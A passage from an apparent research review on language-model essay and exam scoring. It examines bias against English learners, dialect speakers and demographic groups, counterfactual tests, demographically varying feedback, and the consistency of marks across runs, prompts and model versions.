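| Kappa for English learners | .69 | .67 | .54 | .61 |
| Kappa for other students | .80 | .74 | .63 | .71 |
| Extra size of error for English learners, in points | 0.69 | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.35 |
| Variation in error that group explains, among students with the same human mark | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.6% |

In the third row, only PEG's figure is statistically significant. PEG's errors were about 0.7 points larger for English learners, while the three language models' errors were about the same size for both groups. In the last row, the language models' figures are significant and PEG's is not.

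Huang and Wilson conclude that the language models reduced the overt bias but left subtler inequities. The first claim is reasonable. PEG probably made larger errors on weak essays, whoever wrote them, and English learners probably wrote more weak essays, which would explain why PEG's gap faded among students with the same human mark. The second is harder to support because the percentages in the last row are all tiny, and the difference between PEG's 0.6% and Gemini's 0.9% could easily be chance.

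Their measures also ignore the direction of an error. They define the score difference as the distance between the machine mark and the human mark, whichever is higher, so even PEG's gap could mean that English learners got marks that were too high. The language models' raw errors were if anything slightly smaller for English learners, and the adjusted difference could even be in those students' favor. A table of signed errors would have shown whether English learners were marked too high or too low, which matters most to the students.

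Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, offer an example procedure for identifying and measuring bias when large language models mark essays written by multilingual learners. They consider this check an important step before schools adopt these models.

### Correct physics in weak German

Weaker English is often a legitimate reason for a lower mark in an essay test, but usually not in a physics test. In *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, Feser and Tschisgale (2026) used 116 answers by ninth graders in Hamburg to a question about two astronauts whose radio fails. The students had to explain why one astronaut can't hear the other shout, but can hear him faintly once their helmets touch. An expert had marked each answer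 from 0 to 2 for its physics and, separately, from 0 to 4 for its vocabulary and sentence structure, ignoring spelling.

Nine trained engines and two prompted models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, then marked the physics answers. The prompted models received the expert's rubric and marked every answer ten times. GPT-4.1 marked too low 23.0 percent of the time and too high 4.5 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini marked too low 15.0 percent of the time and too high 10.6 percent of the time.

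Each of the 11 engines was more likely to give too low a mark to answers in weaker German than to answers in better German that had the same physics mark from the expert. The effect was statistically significant for five of them. Each step down the language scale multiplied the odds of too low a mark by 1.3 to 3.9, depending on the engine. Doubling the odds would raise a 15 percent risk to about 26 percent.

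Noise in the expert's marks could create a false effect of this kind, because students with better German also tended to give better explanations. Such noise probably explains little of the effect here, since a second expert who marked about a third of the answers agreed very closely with the first. The larger weakness is that all the answers are to one question. The study also did not compare groups of students, but a group with weaker German would be more exposed to this error.

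Feser and Tschisgale note that physics teachers show the same bias. They suggest that the difficulty may lie in the task, because a marker has to find the physics in the student's words, and vague wording makes this harder. A prompted model can therefore share a human bias without having learned it from human marks.

### Where the findings agree, and which models they cover

Most of the group results concern models that are now several generations old:

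| Finding | Models | Found again in newer models? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra deduction for Asian American students | GPT-4o | No evidence yet, and a different prompt removed it from GPT-4o |
| Larger errors for non-native writers whom the model can identify | GPT-4o | No evidence yet |
| Small differences for English learners with the same human mark | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 | No evidence yet |
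| Marks too low for correct physics in weak language | GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini | Only indirect evidence |
| Score compression | GPT-4o | Yes, in 18 open-weight models |

No published study yet seems to compare the marks that a prompted model released in 2026 gives to different student groups. Rangel and Davalos tested two recent Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, which reached kappas of .75 and .73, but they used only 50 essays. The indirect evidence on language comes from experiments that reword the same text. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that non-native phrasing lowered essay marks, and *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash favored native-sounding research papers, though with little effect on scores.

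Compression is the finding with the most support, and it affects every comparison of group averages. Both studies that tested GPT-4o for gender bias found almost none. The agreement among studies is a little weaker than it looks, because those by Johnson and Zhang, Yang and colleagues, Burleigh and colleagues, and Rangel and Davalos all use PERSUADE or the collection that extends it. Any peculiarity in how the markers who scored those essays worked could therefore affect all four.

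The results for students still learning English conflict. Yang and colleagues found larger errors for some non-native writers, but they cite an earlier test of GPT-4 by Yancey and colleagues that found no significant difference by first language. Whether Huang and Wilson found a difference depended on the measure. The clearest pattern by first language came from a fine-tuned Gemma model, which gave higher marks to writers whose first language was European. There is no equivalent result for prompted models. Gayed notes that researchers had GPT-3 mark the same 12,100 essays from a prompt in 2023, but they did not break down the results by language.

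Small samples probably cause some of the conflict. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a systematic review of language models in second-language testing, found only nine studies that compared subgroups. Of the four that tested for biased measurement, two found no significant difference and two found harsher marking of less proficient learners. The median subgroup had 34 people. If machine and human marks correlate at .75, a comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only a gap of about half a standard deviation, so it could easily miss a gap several times as large as the usual limit of 0.10.

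## Whether the mark changes when only the student's identity or style changes

When average marks differ between groups, one group may have written better. A counterfactual test avoids this problem by giving a scoring engine two versions of the same work that differ only in who the student seems to be or how the work is worded, and checking whether the mark changes. Researchers also test human markers this way. Education Next (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers graded identical writing by a second grader, presented in one case as a Black student's.

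For each essay i, the calculation is a subtraction:

dᵢ = mark with cue A − mark with cue B

The average of dᵢ over all the essays is the effect of the cue. If the differences have a standard deviation of half a mark, 100 essays are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.1 of a mark. The formula uses no human marks, so noise in those marks or a prejudice the markers share can't distort the result. Score compression can't create a difference, though it can shrink one.

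The test does not show which of the two marks is right, and it detects sensitivity only to the cue that changed. An engine that ignores the word "Black" in a prompt may still mark down essays written in African American English. A result from one essay may also not hold for another, even if researchers repeat the test on the first essay many times.

### Labels attached to identical work

Warr, Oster and Isaac (2024), in *Implicit bias in large language models*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical writing samples with different descriptions of the student. The descriptions were of hypothetical eighth graders who differed in race, social class or type of school, according to Delikoura, Fung and Hui's (2025) review of research on language models in education, *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*. Marks were higher when the prompt mentioned race than when it didn't, but "Black" and "White"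 students got similar marks. According to Mishra's (2023) summary in *BAIS*, students described as low-income or as attending public schools got lower marks than those described as affluent and attending elite private schools.

The researchers interpret this as implicit racial bias, because income and school type are associated with race in the United States. But most white American students also attend public schools, so the model may have been responding to social class. Either way, the mark depended on something the assessment was not meant to measure.

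The model was also more likely to show bias when the descriptions changed within a single chat. This could affect a teacher who marks a whole class in one chat. The effect could also be an artifact of the experiment, since submitting the same passage twice with different descriptions may imply that the user expects different marks.

A later experiment put the cue inside the work. Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024), in *Gen AI is Racist. Period*, wrote a paragraph about preparing to study, with some deliberate spelling mistakes, in which the student listens to either "rap" or "classical" music. Five models marked each version 50 times, out of 100. After readers objected that classical music might suggest intelligence or class rather than race, Warr, Mishra and Oster (2024), in *Racist or just biased?*, repeated the experiment with "country" in place of "classical". These are the average marks:

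| Model | Classical | Rap | Country | Rap, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 83.5 | 83.9 | 85.1 |
| Claude Opus | 81.0 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 80.5 |
| Gemini | 81.4 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 81.4 |

All five models gave "classical" a higher average than "rap", but only GPT-4 Turbo's difference of 1.7 points was statistically significant. With five models, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one difference will pass the usual significance test by luck. Three of the five models gave "rap" a higher average than "country". GPT-4o's average for the same rap paragraph rose by 1.6 points between the two experiments, which is more than the difference between its averages for rap and classical.

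The clearest result was in the written feedback, where Claude wrote at a reading level of grade 9.2 for the classical version and 8.3 for the rap version. In the second experiment, the levels were 8.5 for country and 8.3 for rap, so "classical" seems to have raised the level more than "rap" lowered it. This pattern fits an association with class or academic ability at least as well as one with race, though all the results come from tests on a single paragraph.

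*GenAI and Equity*, a set of slides by Warr on the New Mexico legislature's website, gives a similar example from arithmetic. A student works out the change from $50 after buying three packages at $8.99 each. The average mark was 97.2 when the packages were organic quinoa from Whole Foods and 95.8 when they were rice from Dollar General, a discount chain. The slides don't name the model or give the number of runs, so readers can't tell whether the 1.4-point difference is due to chance.

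### When any personal detail raises the mark

*Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, a study for the 2026 conference of the Comparative and International Education Society, covered 652 adolescents aged 13 to 16, who wrote answers to questions about personal growth and social experiences. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 marked each student's writing out of 100 under four conditions, with and without a rubric and with and without demographic details.

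Adding the details raised marks by 2.2 points on average, and adding the rubric lowered them by 3.0. Adding both made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that newer models may inflate the marks of marginalized students in order to appear fair.

The results by group don't support this very well. Adding the details raised white students' marks by 1.73 points and Hispanic students' by 1.75, while Black and Asian students' marks didn't change significantly. Marks also rose across income and religious groups, even though the researchers had simulated those details because the original data lacked them. A simpler explanation is that both models become more lenient when a prompt describes a person. The study only compared marks given with and without a description, so it can't show whether the same work would get a different mark if the prompt described a different student.

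Ch'ng and Chua (2026), in *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, fine-tuned a small language model on essays from ASAP 2.0, once with the text alone and once with labels for each student's race, gender, income, disability and English-learner status. Adding these labels reduced the model's quadratic weighted kappa from .727 to .656. Average marks rose for every group, by 0.20 for students with disabilities and 0.17 for English learners, compared with 0.13 for students without either label.

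Ch'ng and Chua conclude that the labels made the engine favor disadvantaged groups. Score compression is a strong rival explanation, because the labels also made the engine less accurate. Across the 14 groups they list, those with lower average human marks tended to rise more (r = −.87). A better test would keep the second engine fixed and change only the label on each essay.

### The same answer in a different style

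Changing the wording is closer to what happens in a classroom, because students differ in how they write, but it is harder to do without changing the content.

For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, researchers wrote 60 good answers, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer three ways (with grammar errors, in informal language and with non-native phrasing), making 180 variants. One informal mathematics answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked all the answers on a scale of 1 to 10, with instructions to judge only the content and not to penalize grammar, style or non-standard English.

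The essays still lost marks:

| Change to the essay | Average loss, Llama | Average loss, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses were statistically significant. The paper reports an effect size of 4.25 for the largest, which is the average loss (1.90) divided by the standard deviation of the losses (about 0.45). The small standard deviation means that nearly every informal essay lost a similar amount. This effect size is not comparable with a standardized mean difference, which divides by the spread of students' marks.

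The size of the loss depends on whether the rewriting preserved the content. A casual version of an argument may drop a qualification or make a connection less clear. The study's human marks are attached to the questions, not to the individual rewrites, so they can't rule this out. Markers unaware of the study's purpose could have checked by marking the content of both versions.

In mathematics, only Qwen's deduction of 0.40 for non-native phrasing was statistically significant, and deductions in programming were close to zero. These results do not show that technical subjects are safe, because every original answer was correct, and a model can easily recognize a correct final result. Partly correct explanations are harder to mark, and in Feser and Tschisgale's physics study, weaker German increased the risk of too low a mark. Averages can also hide occasional large errors. Llama deducted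 an average of 0.35 from informal mathematics answers, but the standard deviation was about 1.35, which suggests that most answers lost little or nothing and a few lost several marks.

### Why African American English is hard to test

African American English is a variety of English with its own rules. For example, speakers can leave out "is" in some sentences, and "he be checking" means that he checks regularly. A good counterfactual test would need pairs of essays that differ only in such features.

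Language models write those pairs poorly. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites earlier research in which models routinely lost the original's meaning and tone when converting between African American and mainstream English. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models writing in the dialect got its grammar wrong and reinforced stereotypes. If a model gives such a rewrite a lower mark, the cause may be bad writing that no speaker would produce.

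For *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, UPchieve, a charity that provides free online tutoring, planned to translate tutoring transcripts into African American English and Mexican Spanglish and see whether the marks changed. The models' translations were in outdated, stereotypical dialect or ordinary Spanish, so the team dropped the test.

UPchieve had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus estimate students' mathematics scores from 66 transcripts and compared the estimates with standardized test results. The average error did not differ significantly between racial groups. However, the published degrees of freedom imply that the main analysis included only about 46 sessions across five groups, so it could have missed a large bias.

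UPchieve's staff also noticed that the models tended to treat students as bad at mathematics if they said they were, whether or not it was true. This would be easy to test by adding one such statement to a transcript. If modesty is more common in some cultures, this tendency could lower some groups' marks without any reference to race or dialect.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that a dialect penalty in marking is likely, but does not show how many marks a student would lose. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that models answered multiple-choice questions less accurately when the questions were in non-standard English. It also cites a study in which dialect written by people reduced performance more than dialect generated by automatic rules, so tests that use artificial rewrites may underestimate the problem.

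### When dialect should affect a mark

Whether a lower mark for dialect is unfair depends on what the task measures. Informal grammar in a mathematics answer is irrelevant to the skill being tested, as long as the reasoning is clear. The mark should change in a test of standard English, because using standard forms is part of the skill. There is disagreement about whether dialect should affect the mark when an essay is marked for its argument.

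Suppose the essay on phones said "he be checking his blood sugar" instead of "he checks his blood sugar". The diabetic brother is just as good a reason not to ban phones. The argument for taking off marks anyway has four premises:

1. A school essay measures how well a student writes standard English, as well as how well the student argues.
2. "He be checking" is not standard English.
3. Work that falls short of what a task measures should get a lower mark.
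4. Universities and employers expect standard English, so a mark that ignored it would mislead the student.

The first premise is true only of some tasks. When markers give a single overall mark, they combine language with everything else, so it is difficult to tell how much language should count. *Content vs. Form* (Kunievsky and Pertusi, 2026) estimates how much it does count in human marks for American students' persuasive essays. Students from richer families scored 0.67 points higher on a 1-to-6 scale. The researchers had a language model rewrite the essays in several styles while keeping the arguments, then used statistical models of human marking to predict the new versions' marks.

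Kunievsky and Pertusi attribute 69 percent of the income gap to content, 26 percent to style and 5 percent to different marking standards for the two groups. Style therefore accounts for about 0.17 of a mark. Its share rose from around 25 percent in grade 6 to over 40 percent in grade 11. The calculation rests on the doubtful assumption that good phrasing adds the same amount to the mark whether the argument is strong or weak. Even so, it suggests that ignoring style would leave most of the income gap in place. The paper does not estimate a penalty for dialect.

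The second premise is correct, but a student who writes "he be checking" is following a rule, not making a careless error, and a teacher who wants the standard form needs to teach how the two grammars differ. Models may also react to more than the departure from the standard. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared dialect with standard German in which a program had altered about half the words at random. The models associated dialect with negative traits more strongly than they did the altered text, on every trait except friendliness. A penalty that reflects such associations would be too large even in a test of standard German.

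The third premise justifies a deduction only for the skill in which the work falls short. If a rubric has separate marks for argument and language, "he be checking" may reduce the language mark, but the argument mark should stay the same unless the reader can't follow the meaning. A counterfactual test can check each mark separately. The essay results for Llama and Qwen are worrying because both models lowered marks that were not supposed to depend on language.

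The fourth premise is the strongest practical reason to assess standard English, since a student who is never told about the difference may be at a disadvantage later. Critics reply that employers' expectations can be prejudiced, and that a test that enforces them helps preserve them. But even someone who accepts the premise should prefer a separate language mark, because it shows the student what to work on, while a lower mark for argument wrongly suggests that the reasoning was weak.

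Together, the four premises support a penalty for dialect only where the rubric asks for standard English, and only in the mark for language. An engine that lowers the mark for argument because of dialect is biased, even if human markers do the same.

### Feedback that changes with the student

Two students can get the same mark but very different advice. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models comment on 600 eighth-grade essays from PERSUADE, half about compulsory community service and half about a landform on Mars that looks like a face. They asked the models for comments that would best address the student's needs, then added one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino."

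For each label, they found the 20 words that most distinguished its feedback from the feedback for a contrasting label or for no label. They then measured what percentage of the words in the comments came from that list, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic:

| Label | No label | With the label | With the contrasting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learner | 4.9% | 8.7% | |
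| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% | |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% | 6.8% (motivated) |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% (white) |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% (white) |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% (white) |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% | 5.7% (male) |

These percentages exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the researchers chose the words from the same feedback in which they counted them. The word lists for race and gender also depended on the essay question. Only 24 to 38 percent of the top words appeared for both questions, although many of the others were near-synonyms.

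The content of the comments changed with the student's label. When a student was labeled an English learner, the models wrote more about spelling and verb tenses and less about evidence and counterarguments. The Hispanic label had a similar effect, although it gives no information about how well a student knows English. One comment was "Remember to use standard English spelling and grammar to convey your argument effectively." Students labeled Black got more praise and fewer comments on evidence and claims, while those labeled white got more advice on those points.

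Some adjustment is reasonable, since the prompt called for it. Shorter sentences may help a student with a learning disability, and an English learner may want corrections. But each essay was the same under every label, so its argument had the same weaknesses. A student who is told only about capital letters, or only that a story is powerful, has less chance to fix those weaknesses in the next draft.

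Mathematics feedback can vary in the same way. Delikoura and colleagues describe a study by Price and colleagues in which ChatGPT responded to mathematical writing labeled with different student identities. It tended to portray Black students as exceptional and white and Asian students neutrally. The portrayal of Black students treats their success as a surprise, even though it sounds favorable.

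### Whether anyone would tell the engine a student's race

Experiments that label a student's race are easy to interpret but don't much resemble ordinary marking. State testing engines usually receive only the response, and Warr and colleagues acknowledge that teachers would not normally tell a chatbot a student's race. They also suspect, but can't prove, that OpenAI trained its models to be careful when a prompt mentions race. If they are right, a test that uses race labels could find no bias in a model that still responds to subtler cues.

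Names are a more realistic test than labels, because teachers may paste in an essay with the student's name at the top. When Tan and colleagues replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, some of the same changes appeared in the feedback, but they were smaller and less consistent. Muñoz Sánchez, Dobnik and colleagues, in *Did the Names I Used within My Essay Affect My Score?*, tested the effect of names that appear inside essays by second-language learners. Ch'ng and Chua report that swapping names associated with different ethnic groups had no apparent effect on the trained engines' marks.

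Labels for English learners, disabilities and motivation are more likely to reach a scoring engine. A teacher might mention them to get better advice, and Tan and colleagues point out that education companies can now link test scores, attendance and demographic data in student profiles. Software that adds such a profile to every prompt would recreate the conditions of the experiment without the teacher noticing.

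Schools can reduce this risk by leaving personal details out of the prompt when they want a mark. Cues in the writing remain, since models can sometimes infer a student's first language from an unlabeled essay. In the most relevant missing experiment, speakers of African American English would write both versions of each essay, and current models would mark argument and language separately.

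## Whether the same work gets the same mark twice

The essay about phones can get a different mark even if its text stays the same, for four reasons. The same model may give a different answer when it runs again. A teacher may reword the prompt, or mark the essay after others in the same chat. The company may replace the model with a new version, or the essay may go to a different marker, whether a person or another company's model. An engine can be consistent in one of these ways and inconsistent in another, so a figure for repeated runs is of little use in predicting what a new version will do.

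### Why some engines repeat themselves exactly

A feature-based engine counts the same errors in the phone essay every time and multiplies the counts by the same weights, so the total can't change. A neural network that turns an essay directly into a number also gives the same mark every time, as long as nobody retrains it.

A prompted model writes its mark as text. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text and then picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance there is in the choice. If pᵢ is the probability of option i at a temperature of 1, the probability at temperature T is:

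pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose the model gives the phone essay a 3 with probability 0.5, a 4 with probability 0.4 and a 2 with probability 0.1. At a temperature of 1, two runs give the same mark 42 percent of the time. At 0.2, a 3 becomes more likely, and the two runs agree 63 percent of the time. At 0, the model always picks the most likely mark, a 3. If the model writes an explanation before the mark, chance also affects the explanation, which may in turn affect the mark.

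Schools can't always turn the temperature down. Jiao, Choi and Hua (2025), in *Exploring the Utilities of the Rationales from Large Language Models*, ran GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.2 but had to run GPT-5 at 1, because OpenAI did not allow a lower setting. Even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical marks. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gives two reasons. Companies process many users' requests in batches, which can slightly change how the computer rounds its calculations. Many models also send each piece of text through only some of their internal networks, and that routing can vary.

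Training on human marks does not remove the randomness if the engine still writes its mark as text. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three models to mark handwritten exams and ran each one five times with random sampling turned on. The most consistent model gave identical marks across its runs on only 49.8 percent of the criteria. Setting a model to always pick the most likely option avoids this source of variation.

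### How researchers measure consistency

The simplest measure is repeat agreement, the percentage of pieces of work that get the same mark every time they are scored. Like exact agreement with a human marker, it treats a small change in the mark the same as a large one.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, compares the size of the changes with the differences between students. In its usual form for single marks, it is:

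ICC = variance between students / (variance between students + variance between markings of the same work)

An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1 means that every marking gives the same result. Suppose repeated marks for one essay have a standard deviation of 2 points out of 100. If the standard deviation between students is 8, the ICC is 64/68, or .94. In a class of more similar students, with a standard deviation of 3, the same marker has an ICC of 9/13, or .69. A marker can therefore have a high ICC even if its marks often change slightly. The fine-tuned model that repeated only 49.8 percent of its marks had an ICC of .874.

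Neither measure shows where the changes come from. To find out, researchers can use generalizability theory, in which they have several markers mark several tasks by the same students, then divide the variance in the marks among its sources. Some of the variance comes from differences between students, which the test is meant to measure. Some comes from differences in how hard the tasks are, and some from differences in how harsh the markers are. The rest comes from combinations, such as a student who does unusually well on one task or a marker who likes one student's style.

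If everyone does the same tasks and has the same markers, harsh markers and hard tasks don't affect the order of the students. The error that does affect the order is:

relative error = σ²(student × task) / nₜ + σ²(student × marker) / nₘ + σ²(remainder) / (nₜ × nₘ)

Here σ² is a variance, nₜ is the number of tasks and nₘ is the number of markers. The generalizability coefficient is the variance between students divided by that variance plus the relative error. When the mark itself matters, as it does with a fixed pass mark, the error must also include the variance from differences in how harsh the markers are and how hard the tasks are.

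In this invented example, the variances are 0.60 for students, 0.20 for student × task, 0.05 for student × marker, 0.20 for the remainder, 0.10 for markers and 0.05 for tasks:

| Design | Reliability of the order | Reliability of the mark itself |
|---|---|---|
| One task, one marker | .57 | .50 |
| One task, ten markers | .73 | .68 |
| Ten tasks, all with the same marker | .87 | .75 |

Adding nine tasks improves the ranking of students more than adding nine markers does, because one essay is a limited sample of what a student can write. But the same marker's harshness affects all ten tasks equally, so the extra tasks improve the reliability of the mark itself less than that of the ranking.

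*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating language learners' work, treats prompts and models as sources of variance in the same way. When a researcher only wants to rank students, a prompt does harm if it changes their order, but not if it lowers every mark by the same amount. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the method to two human and seven AI raters. Its sample of 30 students is small for estimating so many variances.

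### How consistent human markers are

In England, exam boards check their examiners with work that senior examiners have already marked. The senior examiners' mark is called the definitive mark, and a student's definitive grade is the one they would get if every answer received that mark. Ofqual research published in 2018 put the chance of getting the definitive grade at 96 percent in a mathematics qualification, but only 52 percent in a combined English language and literature qualification.

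Commentators often summarize such results by saying that one exam grade in four is wrong. The Business of Assessment's *Why do assessment commentators denigrate examiners and exam marking?* objects that an essay has no single correct mark. If its quality lies between 14 and 16, an examiner who gives it a 14 has not made a mistake just because a senior examiner would have given it a 15. This is a good reason to avoid the word "wrong", but if the grade boundary is 15, the student's grade still depends on who marks the essay.

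People can be much more consistent when the rubric is specific. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), four people marked physics exams with a checklist and reached an intraclass correlation (ICC) of .94, or .89 for students in the middle of the range.

These figures compare marks given by different people, so the fair equivalent for machines is to compare marks given by different models. A model that repeats its own marks is more like one examiner marking the same script twice. Many claims that machines are more consistent than people confuse these two kinds of consistency.

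### Repeated runs of language models

When models mark the same work repeatedly, their consistency ranges from nearly perfect to alarmingly poor. *AI in University Assessment*, a report by the Cambridge-based project OPRAISE, tested three models on 100 psychology essays over five days at a temperature of 0. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT's ordinary web page to mark 15 first-year bioscience essays five times on seven criteria. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) used OpenAI models to mark 23 students' programming notebooks five times.

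| Model | Work | Identical marks | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Psychology essays | 99% | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Psychology essays | 98% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | Psychology essays | 84% | .97 |
| GPT-4o | Bioscience essays | | .84 to .97 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Bioscience essays | | .50 to .91 |
| GPT-4.1 | Programming notebooks | 65% | |
| GPT-5 | Programming notebooks | 13% | |

Newer models are not always more consistent. GPT-5.1 was less consistent than GPT-4o, and GPT-5 was much less consistent than GPT-4.1. For the notebooks, the likely reason is temperature, which the researchers could set to 0 for GPT-4.1 but not below 1 for GPT-5. A student's total varied by up to 5 points between runs of GPT-5 and by no more than 1 point between runs of GPT-4.1. *Beyond Unit Tests* cites students who compared marking by language models to a slot machine.

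Kay and colleagues report that when ChatGPT marked the same essay repeatedly, its marks on a single criterion typically varied by about 5 points out of 100 in either direction. They considered this steady enough to use only one run per essay in the rest of their study. The overall mark should vary less, because it combines seven criteria and some of the differences cancel out. Even so, British degree classes are mostly 10 points wide, so a small difference can put an essay in another class.

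*Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test, in which a model marked 435 geometry exams four times. Across pairs of runs, an exam's total out of 40 was identical 67.5 percent of the time but differed by more than a point 22.8 percent of the time. The average change was almost zero, so these differences would not have shown up in the class average.

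### What the prompt and the rubric change

A model that always gives an essay the same mark under the same prompt may still give it a different mark when a teacher rewrites the prompt. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested this by giving five open-weight models a short prompt and a long one, at a temperature of 0. The short prompt gave only the marking scale and the names of any separate qualities to mark, such as grammar or cohesion. The long one added the full rubric. The essays came from three public collections, ASAP 2.0, ELLIPSE and DREsS, and the last two contain work by people learning English.

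These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the model that agreed best with human markers, and GPT-OSS 120B, one of the worst. Each cell gives the average machine mark minus the average human mark, with the quadratic weighted kappa in brackets:

| Model and essays | Short prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, ASAP 2.0 (one overall mark) | −0.39 (.53) | −0.05 (.60) |
| Llama, ELLIPSE (six separate marks) | −0.66 (.32) | −0.83 (.24) |
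| Llama, DREsS (three separate marks) | −0.19 (.41) | −0.34 (.39) |
| GPT-OSS, ASAP 2.0 (one overall mark) | −1.47 (.12) | −0.68 (.30) |

Adding the rubric raised GPT-OSS's average mark by almost 0.8 on a six-point scale. The rubric improved agreement when the models gave one overall mark, but usually worsened it when they gave several. Kucia and colleagues suggest that a long list of requirements interferes with the separate judgments and makes the models too strict. They didn't test this explanation, and they used only one wording of each kind of prompt, so the length of the prompt may not be the cause.

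The models were harshest on grammar and conventions such as punctuation. With the short prompt, Llama marked grammar in the ELLIPSE essays 1.04 points lower than people did on a five-point scale, but cohesion only 0.12 points lower. The prompt did not mention that the writers were learning English, and the human markers may have made allowances for this. A teacher who used the model to mark grammar would therefore unintentionally apply a stricter standard than the human markers did.

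A marked example in the prompt can affect GPT-4o's agreement with human markers more than temperature does. In the physics study with the checklist, the researchers added GPT-4o's marks to those of the four people. The ICC for all five markers was .90 to .92 when the prompt contained no marked example, and .78 to .92 when it contained one. Changing the temperature made little difference. These figures overstate GPT-4o's agreement with the humans, because six of the ten possible pairs of markers consisted of two humans.

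Researchers have measured the effect of marking order much less. When a model marks a whole class in one chat, its input includes the earlier essays and marks, so a weak essay might get a higher mark if it follows several worse ones. Kay and colleagues kept their 50 essays in the same order throughout and did not analyze the effect of that order. Marking the same class again in reverse order would be a simple test.

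### Too harsh or too generous

Studies differ on whether language models mark harshly or generously. Kucia and colleagues found them harsh. In a study that came out in August 2026, Kay and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 generally gave university essays higher marks than academics did. GPT-4o marked school essays far too low in Johnson and Zhang's test, but probably a little too high in a later test that used a different prompt and a related set of essays.

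Score compression helps explain this. A model that pulls every mark toward the middle will give higher marks than people do, on average, if the sample contains many weak essays, and lower marks if it contains many strong ones. Kay and colleagues found that weak essays gained marks and strong ones lost them. OPRAISE found the same with 761 psychology essays from three British universities, where essays that people marked at 75 lost several points on average and those marked at 50 gained several. The automated and human marks matched, on average, somewhere between the upper 50s and low 60s. Noise in the human marks exaggerates this pattern, especially in the bioscience study, where a single academic had marked each essay.

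OPRAISE tried 27 combinations of instructions on each model, including some that described the expected spread of marks and warned against compressing it. Even the best combination still compressed the marks. A new version of a model may be harsher or more generous than the last, and OPRAISE warns that its results hold only for the versions it tested. A school that has adjusted for one version's harshness therefore has to check again after every upgrade.

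### A year of AI comparative judgment

A judge's severity matters less in comparative judgment, where the judge sees two pieces of writing and says which is better. A judge who is harsh on both still picks the same one. The British company No More Marking has run such assessments in schools for years and now uses language models for most of the judging.

A statistical model turns thousands of these choices into a scale. In the usual version, if two essays have scale values a and b, the chance that a judge prefers the first is:

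P = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

When two equally good essays are compared, each wins half the time. An essay one unit higher on the scale than the other wins 73 percent of the time. Software finds the values for the essays that best fit all the choices, so one careless choice has little effect.

Christodoulou and Wheadon work for No More Marking, which sells an AI judging service. After a year of AI judging, they report in *The black box of AI assessment* that the company's AI judges agree with one another more than human judges do. The AI assessments also usually have higher separation ratios, which compare the spread of the students' scores with the typical error in them.

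No More Marking found that asking a model for ordinary marks worked less well than comparative judgment. Its *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports a correlation of only 0.5 between students' scores on one assessment and the next when a model gave the marks, against more than 0.7 for human comparative judgment. AI comparative judgment also produced high correlations in a comparison covering about 23,000 children who took assessments in Year 2 and Year 3.

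The Year 3 results allow another check, because almost half the schools chose AI judges. The average score was 493 in both groups of schools, but the standard deviation was 39 with AI judges and 46 without. The company is not sure why. The AI judges may have compressed the scores, or they may have added less random error, which would also reduce the spread. If error were the whole explanation, it would have to make up at least 28 percent of the variance in the human-judged scores. The students in the two groups may also have differed, because schools chose their own method.

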